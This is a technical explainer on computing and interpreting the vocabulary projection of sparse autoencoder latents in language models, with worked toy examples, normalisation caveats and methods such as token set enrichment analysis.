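# Projecting a sparse autoencoder latent's decoder vector onto the vocabulary

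## What is a dictionary latent, and why compare it with words?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is called a latent, or in many papers a "feature". Training gives each latent a rule for computing a number, which is zero on most text, and a direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. It doesn't label the latents, so researchers have to work out what each one stands for, if anything. One method that takes little computation is to multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that the language model uses to score candidates for the next word. This produces one number per vocabulary entry, and together these numbers are called the latent's vocabulary projection, or its logit weights. Researchers commonly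 read the entries with the highest numbers as what the latent promotes and those with the lowest as what it suppresses.

Whether that reading is sound depends on how a language model arrives at its next word, and on what exactly the autoencoder takes apart.

### How a model scores the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, entries in a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. " Dashboard" with a leading space and "Dashboard" without one are different tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work in this area, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each position in the text by a vector of 768 numbers. An embedding matrix supplies the initial vector, and a stack of layers then modifies it. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block fetches information from earlier positions. The MLP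 (multi-layer perceptron) block, which some papers call the feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. It computes a few thousand intermediate values, called neurons, and turns them back into a vector of the original size.

Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since the stream does no processing of its own and all the layers exchange information through it. In the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

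$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the vectors that the attention block and the MLP block of layer $k$ have added.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream with a final normalisation and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This matrix holds one vector per vocabulary token, and the dot product of that vector with the normalised stream is the token's logit, a raw score that may be positive or negative. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

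A model has tied embeddings if the same matrix embeds the input tokens and scores the output tokens, and untied embeddings if training fits a separate matrix for each job. Elhage and colleagues point out that the word "unembedding" can mislead in the untied case, because we shouldn't expect the second matrix simply to undo the first. A model with no layers would do best if its two matrices together turned each token into a likely next one, such as "Barack" into "Obama".

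The stream is a sum and the unembedding is a linear map, so the logits are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that one can multiply each block's output by the unembedding separately, add the results, and get the same logits (leaving aside a complication from the final normalisation). Each term in the sum therefore makes its own contribution to the score of every token. The terms can also be smaller pieces than whole block outputs, provided that they add up to the same total.

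### What the autoencoder takes apart

Single MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is a problem for using a neuron as the smaller piece. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover those combinations.

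It does so in two steps. For an activation vector $x$, an encoder computes how active each latent $i$ is, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from the answers:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ and $c_i$ are learned offsets. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises the sum of the activities $f_i$, which leaves most latents at zero for any given token. The vectors $d_i$ usually have length one. Barez and colleagues explain that without this constraint, training could reduce the penalty by making the activities tiny and the vectors long, with no real gain in sparsity. Later designs change how active latents are chosen (a "top-k" SAE keeps only the k largest) but retain the decoding step, so the vocabulary projection applies to them in the same way. The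 dictionaries are large. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, which is 8 and 32 times the number of entries in the vectors they decompose.

Each latent has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when the latent is active, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to how active it is. The two vectors don't have to point the same way, so a latent might become active at "Barack" and add a direction that favours "Obama". Shu and colleagues use the same distinction to sort methods for naming latents. Input-based explanations gather activating examples, which are passages of text on which the latent is especially active. Output-based explanations, which include the vocabulary projection, start from the decoder vector.

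If $x$ is the residual stream, then $f_i(x)\,d_i$ is one term in the sum that makes up $x$, to the extent that the SAE's reconstruction is accurate, and one can pass that term by itself through the unembedding. The activity $f_i(x)$ multiplies all the resulting numbers equally, so the ranking of the tokens depends only on $d_i$ and the unembedding, and one can compute it without any text. The unembedding has a vector for each token, so a researcher can compare the unlabelled direction $d_i$ with vectors that already have labels.

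The comparison is also interesting because standard SAE training uses the model's activations but not its predictions. Bricken and colleagues stress this because an SAE could in principle learn structure in the training text that the model doesn't use. If a latent pushes the output towards sensible tokens, that is some evidence that the model does use it, and nothing in the training objective rewarded that result.

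### Direct and indirect effects

A pot of soup passes along a line of cooks, each of whom tastes it and adds something. The second cook adds chilli. The heat that the chilli itself brings to the served bowl is its direct effect. Its indirect effect is what the later cooks do in response, such as the fourth cook adding cream after tasting the heat and the fifth adding lime because the soup is spicy.

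A latent affects the model's output both directly and indirectly. Its decoder vector stays in the residual stream and reaches the unembedding, while later attention and MLP blocks also take it as input and add outputs that depend on it. The vocabulary projection covers only the direct effect, so it can be accurate about that and still give a poor idea of the latent's overall effect.

How much this matters varies by latent, but there is a general reason to expect that it often does. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding matrices mostly interact with a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. A latent that writes mainly into those remaining dimensions may be important to later layers but have little direct effect on the logits. It will still have a list of top tokens, because projecting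 any vector onto the vocabulary produces a ranking.

### From the logit lens to latent dashboards

People began reading internal vectors as words a few years before they applied the practice to SAEs. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which takes the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final steps to it, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a provisional prediction for each layer. Barez and colleagues write that these predictions are usually diffuse in early layers and narrow towards the final answer in later ones, with exceptions. They also note the standing objection that intermediate activations may not be in the right format for the unembedding.

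The logit lens projects the entire residual stream onto the vocabulary. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied the same operation to much smaller pieces. They describe each MLP neuron as pairing a "key", the weights that decide how strongly the neuron responds to the input, with a "value", the vector it then adds to the output. The block's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by its neuron's response. If we replace "key" with "encoder vector" and "value" with "decoder vector", this is very nearly the SAE's formula, and people now ask the same questions about latents that Geva and colleagues asked about MLP neurons.

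They worked with a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For the keys, they retrieved the 25 text prefixes that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled neurons, and graduate students in language processing found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. For the values, they multiplied each vector by the output embedding matrix and checked whether the top token matched the next token in the neuron's strongest example. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%. That is low, but the test required an exact match in a vocabulary of about 270,000 entries, where random guessing would succeed 0.0004% of the time. Some values matched much more often. One in layer 15 had "each" as its top token, which was the next word in 68% of the 50 prefixes that most activated its neuron, including one from a sentence about bees and wasps that resemble each other.

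In the follow-up paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) no longer required a match with the input. Annotators looked at the top 30 tokens of a value vector and marked any pattern that at least four of the tokens shared. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top, and another had "which", "whose", "whom" and "where". Overall, 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 belonged to some such concept, and 55.1% in the Wikipedia model. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, the figures were 16% in GPT-2 and 22.7% in the Wikipedia model, so the effect is real, but annotators also find a fair number of patterns in noise. Splitting the MLP output into value vectors also mattered, because when annotators looked at the output of a whole MLP block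 in GPT-2, the share fell to 11.8%, excluding stopwords and punctuation.

The 2022 paper found concepts in all layers, whereas the 2020 paper found matches only in the upper ones. The papers used different measures, so these results don't contradict each other, but evidently the tokens in a list can be related to one another without having much to do with the text that activates the neuron. In the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues also cut the toxicity of GPT-2's generated text by almost half by raising the weights of ten value vectors, which shows that at least some of these vectors can change what the model writes.

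In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and published each latent's activating examples beside its logit weights. Their best-known example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Most of the latent's logit weights were near zero, but a small, separate group was much higher. These weights belonged to Arabic characters and to the partial character codes from which the model assembles them. When the team set the latent to zero on real text, the model became worse at predicting Arabic, as expected from the latent's logit weights.

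The setting was favourable because a one-layer model has no later layers to respond to what a latent writes, so apart from the normalisation, the direct effect is the whole effect. The researchers noted that this linearity also made their results less certain to carry over to deeper models. It is also not obvious that a dictionary is always needed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the MLP's own vectors are almost as interpretable as SAE latents.

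The display spread to deep models regardless. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform founded by Johnny Lin, lets users search more than 50 million latents and other vectors in models from GPT-2 to 2026 releases such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Its documentation page, *SAE Features*, describes an "Anthropic-style dashboard" that shows the top positive and negative logits, the top activations and, for many latents, a label written by another language model. Many people first see a vocabulary projection on this dashboard.

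The promoted and suppressed tokens vary a good deal, even among latents with similar labels. Neuronpedia has a latent from layer 9 of Google's Gemma 2 9B whose label mentions dashboard interfaces in code. Its five most promoted tokens are all spellings of "dashboard" or its plural, while its suppressed tokens have no obvious theme and include "wine", "Bitter" and a fragment of Polish. For a "dashboard" latent in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the top promoted tokens on Neuronpedia include several forms of the word but also "Walsh". Neuronpedia labels a latent in layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B as concerning dashboard development, but its promoted tokens begin with "VIDED", "Resol" and "Resolved". Anyone looking at such a list will want to know whether its tokens belong together, whether they match the text on which the latent is active, and whether they indicate how the latent affects the model's output.

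## How is the projection computed, and what do its numbers mean?

The scores on a latent's dashboard come from one matrix multiplication, which we can do by hand if the vocabulary is small enough. Most of the difficulty is in the final normalisation.

### From decoder vector to token scores

Suppose that we have an SAE trained on the residual stream, and that one of its latents has activity $a$ at some position in a text. The latent contributes the vector $a\,d$ to the stream there, where $d$ is its decoder vector. That vector is still one of the terms when the stream reaches the final normalisation. Call the final stream $h$ and the sum of all its other terms $u$, so that $h = u + a\,d$. To isolate the direct effect, we treat $u$ as fixed, although in reality some of its terms are responses to the latent. (Including those responses would mean putting a Jacobian between $d$ and the unembedding.)

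GPT-2 uses a normalisation called LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write it as

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries of $h$, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are vectors that the model learns in training. Llama and Gemma models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and has no bias. Its $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the entries.

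RMSNorm is the simpler case. The logits are $W_U(\gamma \odot h)/\sigma$, where the unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per token. If we hold $\sigma$ at the value it has on this text, the expression is linear in $h$, and the latent's share of the logits is

$$\Delta z = \frac{a}{\sigma}\, W_U(\gamma \odot d)$$

The vector $W_U(\gamma \odot d)$ is the vocabulary projection. The activity and $\sigma$ are each a single positive number that multiplies every entry, so neither can change the order of the tokens.

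This also means that the printed scores aren't changes in logits. A token with a score of 1.5 gains 1.5 logits only where $a$ equals $\sigma$, and the list includes neither value. Bricken and colleagues listed ways the scores might overstate a latent's importance. The scores might be too small to matter even after multiplication by the activity, or the latent might be active only where other latents make the tokens it promotes very unlikely. They also worried that holding $\sigma$ fixed might be a poor approximation. Their ablations convinced them that none of these problems affected the Arabic latent, but one can't tell that from the scores alone.

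### An example with five tokens

In a model with a three-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of five tokens, a latent might have the unit-length decoder vector $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Without the gain, the score for "dog" is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 + 0 \times 0 = 2.2$. The last column uses a gain of $(1, 0.5, 1)$, which halves the second entry of $d$ before the multiplication.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Score without gain | Score with gain |
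|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| dog | (1, 2, 0) | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| the | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| ing | (−1, 0, 1) | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| not | (−2, −1, 0) | −2.0 | −1.6 |

Multiplying $d$ by the unembedding matrix as stored leaves out the gain and gives "dog" as the top token. With the gain included, the top token is "cat", which is correct because the model always applies its gain.

The token "the" has the longest row in the matrix but scores zero because its row is at right angles to $d$. The score is a dot product, so it depends on both the row's length and its alignment with $d$. If $d$ had a small positive third entry, the score for "the" would rise more than any other token's.

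### Only differences between tokens matter

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces. If we added 10 to all five scores, the latent would have the same effect on the probabilities. The zero point is therefore a convention, and it varies between tools. Bricken and colleagues shift each latent's scores so that their median is zero. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, instead subtracts the mean row of the unembedding from every row, which makes the mean score zero. According to its documentation, this makes us less likely to be misled by a component that "just add[s] something to every logit".

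In the example without gain, the median is already zero but the mean is 0.32. Under the TransformerLens convention, "the" would score −0.32 and look slightly suppressed, although the latent has not changed. The sign of a score close to zero therefore means little.

A high positive score doesn't guarantee that the token becomes more probable, either. Write $s_t$ for the score of token $t$ and $p_v$ for the current probability of token $v$. When the activity rises slightly from zero, the logarithm of $p_t$ changes at the rate

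$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(s_t - \sum_v p_v s_v\Big)$$

so a token gains only if its score beats the average score, weighted by what the model already expects. Suppose that the model has put half its probability on "cat" and half on "dog", and that there is no gain. The weighted average is 2.1, and "cat" has 2.0. With $a = \sigma = 1$, the latent lowers the probability of "cat" from 50% to 45%, even though "cat" is the second most promoted token on its list. "Promoted" is best taken to mean promoted relative to most of the vocabulary.

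### The effect on odds is exponential

A latent's contribution to the logits is proportional to its activity, but softmax exponentiates the logits. For any two tokens $t$ and $v$, the latent multiplies the odds $p_t/p_v$ by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{a\,(s_t - s_v)}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and the scores without gain, "dog" scores 0.2 higher than "cat", so the latent multiplies the dog-to-cat odds by 1.22 at $a = 1$ and by 2.72 at $a = 5$. Making the latent five times as active raises the factor to the fifth power. The factors are much larger for tokens whose scores are further apart. "Dog" scores 4.2 higher than "not", which gives a factor of 67 at $a = 1$ and more than a billion at $a = 5$. With the gain included, "dog" scores 0.2 lower than "cat", and the dog-to-cat factors become 0.82 at $a = 1$ and 0.37 at $a = 5$.

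This may partly explain why weak activity is often harder to interpret than strong activity. When Bricken and colleagues sorted the Arabic latent's activity by strength, Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens on which the latent was barely active and 98% of those on which its activity was above 5. The weakest activity is therefore mostly on other text, but its direct effect on the odds is exponentially smaller, so it changes the output little.

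The exponential rule covers only a latent's direct effect on the output, so it is most useful for latents in a model's last layers. An earlier latent probably affects the output mostly through later blocks, whose responses don't necessarily grow in a simple way with the latent's activation.

### Gain, centring and bias

The gain is the easiest part of the normalisation to handle. Multiplying $d$ by $\gamma$ is the same as multiplying each column of $W_U$ by the matching entry of $\gamma$, so one can fold the gain into the unembedding once and then ignore it. The TransformerLens notes, *further comments*, recommend this for every matrix that reads from the stream, on the grounds that it never makes sense to treat the gain and the next matrix as separate. TransformerLens does this by default when it loads a model.

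As a result, the same formula can stand for two different calculations. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) defines the "logit weight distribution" of a GPT-2 latent as the product of $W_U$ and the latent's decoder vector, without mentioning a gain. This product is the full projection if $W_U$ has already absorbed the gain. If $W_U$ comes straight from the model's published weights, the product leaves the gain out, and the top tokens may change, as they did in the example.

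LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the stream's entries. This step is linear, so we can apply it to $d$ by itself, replacing $d$ with $d - \bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the mean of its entries. Subtracting the mean score over the vocabulary only moves the zero point, but subtracting this mean over the stream's dimensions can change the order of the tokens. In the example, the entries of $d$ have a mean of about 0.47, and subtracting it (without gain) changes the scores to 0.6 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog", −1.4 for "the", and −0.6 for both "ing" and "not", which moves "the" from the middle of the list to the bottom. The effect is usually much smaller in a real model, since a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically has only about 4% of its length along the direction that centring removes. TransformerLens also builds this step into the unembedding by removing that direction from the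 folded matrix.

The bias causes a different problem. It is tempting to pass $d$ through the model's own final-normalisation function and multiply the result by $W_U$, because this looks like the most faithful imitation of what the model does. With LayerNorm, the result is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_d}\, W_U\big(\gamma \odot (d - \bar d)\big) + W_U\beta$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $d$. The last term doesn't depend on $d$ at all. It is a fixed list of token scores, and this method adds it to the list of every latent in the dictionary. The model itself adds $W_U\beta$ once at each position, whichever latents are active, so no latent deserves credit for it.

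A bias can put a token at the top of a latent's list even if the latent doesn't promote it. Suppose the five-token model has a bias of $(0, 0, 2)$, ignoring gain and centring to keep the arithmetic short. The bias adds 6 to "the" and 2 to "ing". Normalising $d$ multiplies its scores by $\sqrt{3}$, so "dog" gets 3.8 and "cat" 3.5, and "the" comes first with 6. For a latent that points in the opposite direction, "dog" and "cat" get −3.8 and −3.5, but "the" still comes first with 6. If the same odd tokens top the lists of many unrelated latents, a bias like this is one possible cause.

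RMSNorm is safer in this respect because, applied to $d$ alone, it multiplies the vector by a positive number and by the gain, so the tokens rank in the same order as with a folded gain. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, define their token scores this way for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 latents. They acknowledge that normalising each latent separately is an approximation. They report rank correlations of 0.876 to 0.985 between normalised and unnormalised attention scores, but not for token scores. The TransformerLens advice for RMSNorm models is to fold in the gain and skip both the bias and the centring.

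### What a fixed scale leaves out

So far we have treated $\sigma$ as a constant, but it depends on the whole residual stream, including the latent's own contribution. Whether this matters depends on how we use the numbers.

Treating $\sigma$ as a constant is exact if we only want to divide up the logits the model actually produced. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that treating the standard deviation as a constant doesn't change the result of the computation. It lets us apply the normalisation to each term separately, and the shares add up to the real total. But people usually want to know what difference the latent made, which means comparing the output with what it would have been without the latent, and removing the latent changes $\sigma$.

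For RMSNorm we can work out the difference exactly. Let $\sigma_u$ be the root mean square of the stream without the latent and $\sigma_h$ its value with the latent, and let $z_u$ and $z_h$ be the corresponding logits. Then $W_U(\gamma \odot u) = \sigma_u z_u$, so

$$z_h = \frac{W_U(\gamma \odot u) + a\,W_U(\gamma \odot d)}{\sigma_h} = \frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_h}\, z_u + \frac{a}{\sigma_h}\, W_U(\gamma \odot d)$$

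and subtracting $z_u$ from both sides gives

$$z_h - z_u = \frac{a}{\sigma_h}\, W_U(\gamma \odot d) \;-\; \Big(1 - \frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_h}\Big) z_u$$

The term with $d$ is the vocabulary projection, scaled as before. The other term, which is left out when the scale is treated as fixed, is a multiple of $z_u$, the logits the model would have had without the latent. If the latent makes the stream longer, this term shrinks all of those logits by the same proportion, which makes the prediction less confident; if it makes the stream shorter, the effect is reversed. A list computed only from the weights can't include this term, because $z_u$ is different for every text.

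In an extreme case, the two terms cancel. Suppose the stream in the five-token model is $(3, 4, 0)$, which is $5d$, and the latent adds another $5d$. This doubles the stream's length but keeps its direction, so RMSNorm gives the same output and the logits don't change. Going by the projection (without gain), the dog-to-cat odds would rise by 19%.

The problem remains when the latent is only weakly active. For small $a$, the factor $1 - \sigma_u/\sigma_h$ is approximately $a\,(u \cdot d)/\lVert u \rVert^2$, so both terms shrink in proportion to $a$ and their ratio stays the same. The size of the problem depends on how far $d$ points along the rest of the stream.

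For each attention head in GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues compared the fixed-scale estimate of the head's effect on the correct next token's logit with the true direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as it must be mathematically.

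The 49% error was measured on whole attention heads, one token's logit at a time, so it may overstate the problem for token lists. Part of it could be a shift shared by all tokens, which softmax would cancel. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared the two methods on the three most important neurons in one of GPT-2's late MLP blocks and found that the results differed only in magnitude. A fixed scale seems more reliable for identifying which tokens a latent favours than for measuring how strongly it favours them.

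Treating the LayerNorm scale as fixed can miss most of a neuron's effect. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the final layer, which have large output weights but hardly affect the logits directly. (The entropy of a prediction measures how widely the model spreads its probability.) They found that GPT-2 small's unembedding nearly ignores about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, and that entropy neurons write almost entirely into those. This makes the stream's vector longer without favouring any token, so the final normalisation scales all the logits down. They then set neurons to their average activity, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference to the effect on the model's loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but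 it made a large difference for six entropy neurons. In some cases, the effect with a constant scale was only a small fraction of the total.

Some SAE latents behave in the same way. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined an SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found that some latents aligned with directions that the unembedding maps close to zero shift the output's entropy much more than randomly chosen latents do. Such latents are rare. On the paper's measure of alignment, 99.6% of the dictionary scored below 0.2, and not all of the aligned latents affected entropy. The token scores for such a latent are all close to zero, and its promoted tokens don't indicate any effect on the model's confidence.

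### Latents from other parts of the model

Researchers also train SAEs on activations outside the residual stream. To project a latent from one of these SAEs, they must first find the vector that the latent adds to the stream.

| What the dictionary reconstructs | Vector to project |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | $d$ |
| MLP output | $d$ |
| Attention output | $d$ |
| Attention heads' results before the output matrix $W_O$ | $W_O\,d$ |
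| MLP output, predicted from the MLP's input (transcoder) | $d$ |
| MLP hidden activations | $W_{\text{down}}\,d$ |

The output of an MLP or attention block is added directly to the residual stream, so the entries of a decoder vector trained on it already match the stream's in number and meaning. Some models normalise a block's output before adding it, and for these the projection has to include that step. The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), for instance, reconstruct attention-head outputs that have as many entries as the residual stream, and their decoder vectors need no conversion. Some researchers instead train on the heads' results before the attention block's output matrix is applied, and must apply that matrix to the decoder vectors before projecting them.

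A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its encoder vectors are therefore in the MLP's input space, and its decoder vectors are in the output space. The projection uses only the decoder vector, so the formula doesn't change.

A decoder vector trained on the MLP's hidden activations has one entry per neuron, so it can't go directly into the unembedding. The MLP's output matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, has to convert it first. The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues were of this type, and the team computed the scores as

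$$d\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi\, L\, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

This formula treats vectors as rows, so its operations apply from left to right. Here $\pi$ subtracts the mean, and the diagonal matrix $L$ approximates the scaling in LayerNorm.

GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP block but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so $W_{\text{down}}$ discards at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron space. Any part of $d$ in the discarded dimensions helps the SAE reconstruct the neuron activations but has no effect on the rest of the model. The converted vector also no longer has length one, so two latents in the same dictionary can have scores of very different sizes simply because $W_{\text{down}}$ shrinks one of them more. This makes scores harder to compare between latents than in a residual-stream SAE.

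### The recipe and its cost

The whole procedure takes a few lines. This version assumes that the unembedding has not yet absorbed the gain.

```
v = d                            # a decoder vector that writes to the stream
# v = W_down @ d                 # use this for MLP hidden activations
# v = W_O @ d                    # use this for heads before the output matrix

if final_norm is LayerNorm:
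    v = v - mean(v)              # centre; never add the bias

scores = W_U @ (gain * v)        # one score per token
scores = scores - median(scores) # optional, cannot change the order

promoted   = tokens with the 10 highest scores
suppressed = tokens with the 10 lowest scores
```

Bricken and colleagues also leave out tokens that are extremely rare or that never occur in practice.

For one GPT-2 small latent, the main step is multiplying a 50,257 × 768 matrix by a vector, which takes about 39 million multiplications. To project a whole dictionary, one can put the decoder vectors side by side in a matrix and do a single matrix multiplication. Storage is more likely to be a problem than computing time. The Llama 3.1 8B dictionary that Liu and Deng studied has 32,768 latents, and the model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which gives about 4.2 billion scores. It therefore makes sense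 to work in batches and keep only the highest and lowest scores for each latent. Finding activating examples, by contrast, requires running the language model over a large body of text and recording where every latent is active.

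## What do the token lists look like, and how much of a list is chance?

Dashboards usually show about ten tokens from each end of a latent's list. For GPT-2 small, this leaves out more than 50,000 tokens. The cut-off is a convention. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) treats the top 20 tokens as a faithful explanation of a latent's role, while Geva and colleagues' annotators looked at 30. For some latents, the main pattern is in the part of the list that dashboards don't show.

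In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin looked at how each latent's scores are distributed over the entire vocabulary, using an SAE for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Most latents have a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a few outliers, which are often related words. For latent 6649, a typical example, the most promoted tokens have to do with statistics, and the most suppressed tokens have no obvious theme.

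### The shape of a list

Bloom and Lin described each distribution with three numbers. Let $m$ be the mean of a latent's scores over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and $\tau$ their standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The other two numbers are

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{s_t - m}{\tau}\right)^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{s_t - m}{\tau}\right)^4$$

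Skewness is positive if the longer tail is on the high side and negative if it is on the low side. Kurtosis is large if a few scores are extreme, because the fourth power makes those scores dominate the sum. A bell curve has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3. (Some papers subtract 3, so that a bell curve gets 0.)

Suppose a latent's scores follow a bell curve, except for 50 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which score eight standard deviations above the mean of the rest. Those 50 tokens raise the standard deviation by only 3%, but they raise the skewness from 0 to about 0.4 and the kurtosis from 3 to about 6.2. If a latent instead raises half the vocabulary by two standard deviations and lowers the other half by two, the standard deviation more than doubles and the kurtosis falls to 1.7.

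Latents with high kurtosis and a small standard deviation promote one token or a very small set. Bloom and Lin call these local context features. The most extreme ones promote tokens that close a bracket or a quotation mark. Their prediction features have high skewness and a moderate standard deviation (0.03 to 0.07), and promote larger classes such as digits, words in capitals or verbs in one form. Latent 5382, for example, promotes verbs ending in "-ing".

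The token scores of partition features have a large standard deviation and low kurtosis, and the clearest ones form two separate humps. The humps correspond to whether a token starts with a space and whether it starts with a capital letter. Latent 4467 promotes tokens without a leading space, but this is hard to see on its dashboard because GPT-2 has about 17,000 such tokens, and a top-ten list shows a tiny and possibly unrepresentative sample of them. We could equally say the latent suppresses tokens with a leading space, since only differences between scores matter.

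Suppression features have negative skewness but low kurtosis. Bloom and Lin were unsure whether a clear boundary separates them from partition features, which divide the vocabulary into two groups of tokens. The sizes of those groups may be part of the reason. About a third of GPT-2's tokens lack a leading space, so a latent that raises their logits has a small upper hump and positive skewness. A latent that lowers their logits has negative skewness and looks like a suppression feature, although it separates the same two groups.

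The study describes the four kinds of list but doesn't give exact thresholds for them or count how many latents belong to each, so we can't tell from it how common each kind is.

### The same patterns in neurons

The categories come from earlier work on MLP neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting weights. They used 100 million tokens to look for "universal" neurons, which are active on the same text in every copy. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy passed their threshold. They then multiplied the neurons' output vectors by the unembedding. In the later layers, almost all the universal neurons either promoted a coherent set of tokens, suppressed one, or split the vocabulary in two.

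One neuron raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly used as years. Another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and a third separates tokens with a leading space from those without. Gurnee and colleagues define both prediction and suppression neurons by high kurtosis and tell them apart by the sign of the skewness. Bloom and Lin's suppression features have low kurtosis, so the two studies use "suppression" for different things.

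Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model until the last layers, where suppression neurons outnumber them. GPT-2's tied embeddings might have produced this pattern, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which have untied embeddings, and got largely the same result.

A suppression neuron is active far more often when the next token belongs to the set it suppresses. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years is active mostly where a year is about to appear, rather than where one would be out of place. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and correct for other neurons that have pushed the prediction too far.

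### Testing a list against a set of tokens

Reading the top ten tokens by eye works badly for latents that affect thousands of tokens. Bloom and Lin therefore borrowed a method from biology, where researchers test whether a known set of genes ranks unusually high in a list. Their version, token set enrichment analysis, requires choosing the token sets in advance. For GPT-2 they used sets such as all-caps tokens (2,775), digit-only tokens (1,691), several verb forms identified by an automatic part-of-speech tagger, and the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls.

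For each latent and each set, the method goes down the ranked list from the highest score to the lowest, adding to a running total at every token in the set and subtracting from it at every other token. In the simplest version, the steps are sized so that the total ends at zero, and the enrichment score is the total's greatest distance from zero along the way. If we leave out the gain, the five-token model from the previous section ranks its tokens "dog", "cat", "the", "ing", "not". For the set "cat" and "dog", each step up is 1/2 and each step down is 1/3, so the total reaches 1 after two tokens, which is the highest possible score. For the set "cat" and "ing", the score is 1/3.

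The researcher then plots every latent's score, picks the outliers, and checks each by drawing separate histograms for tokens inside and outside the set. To save time, Bloom and Lin plotted only the 5,000 latents with the highest skewness.

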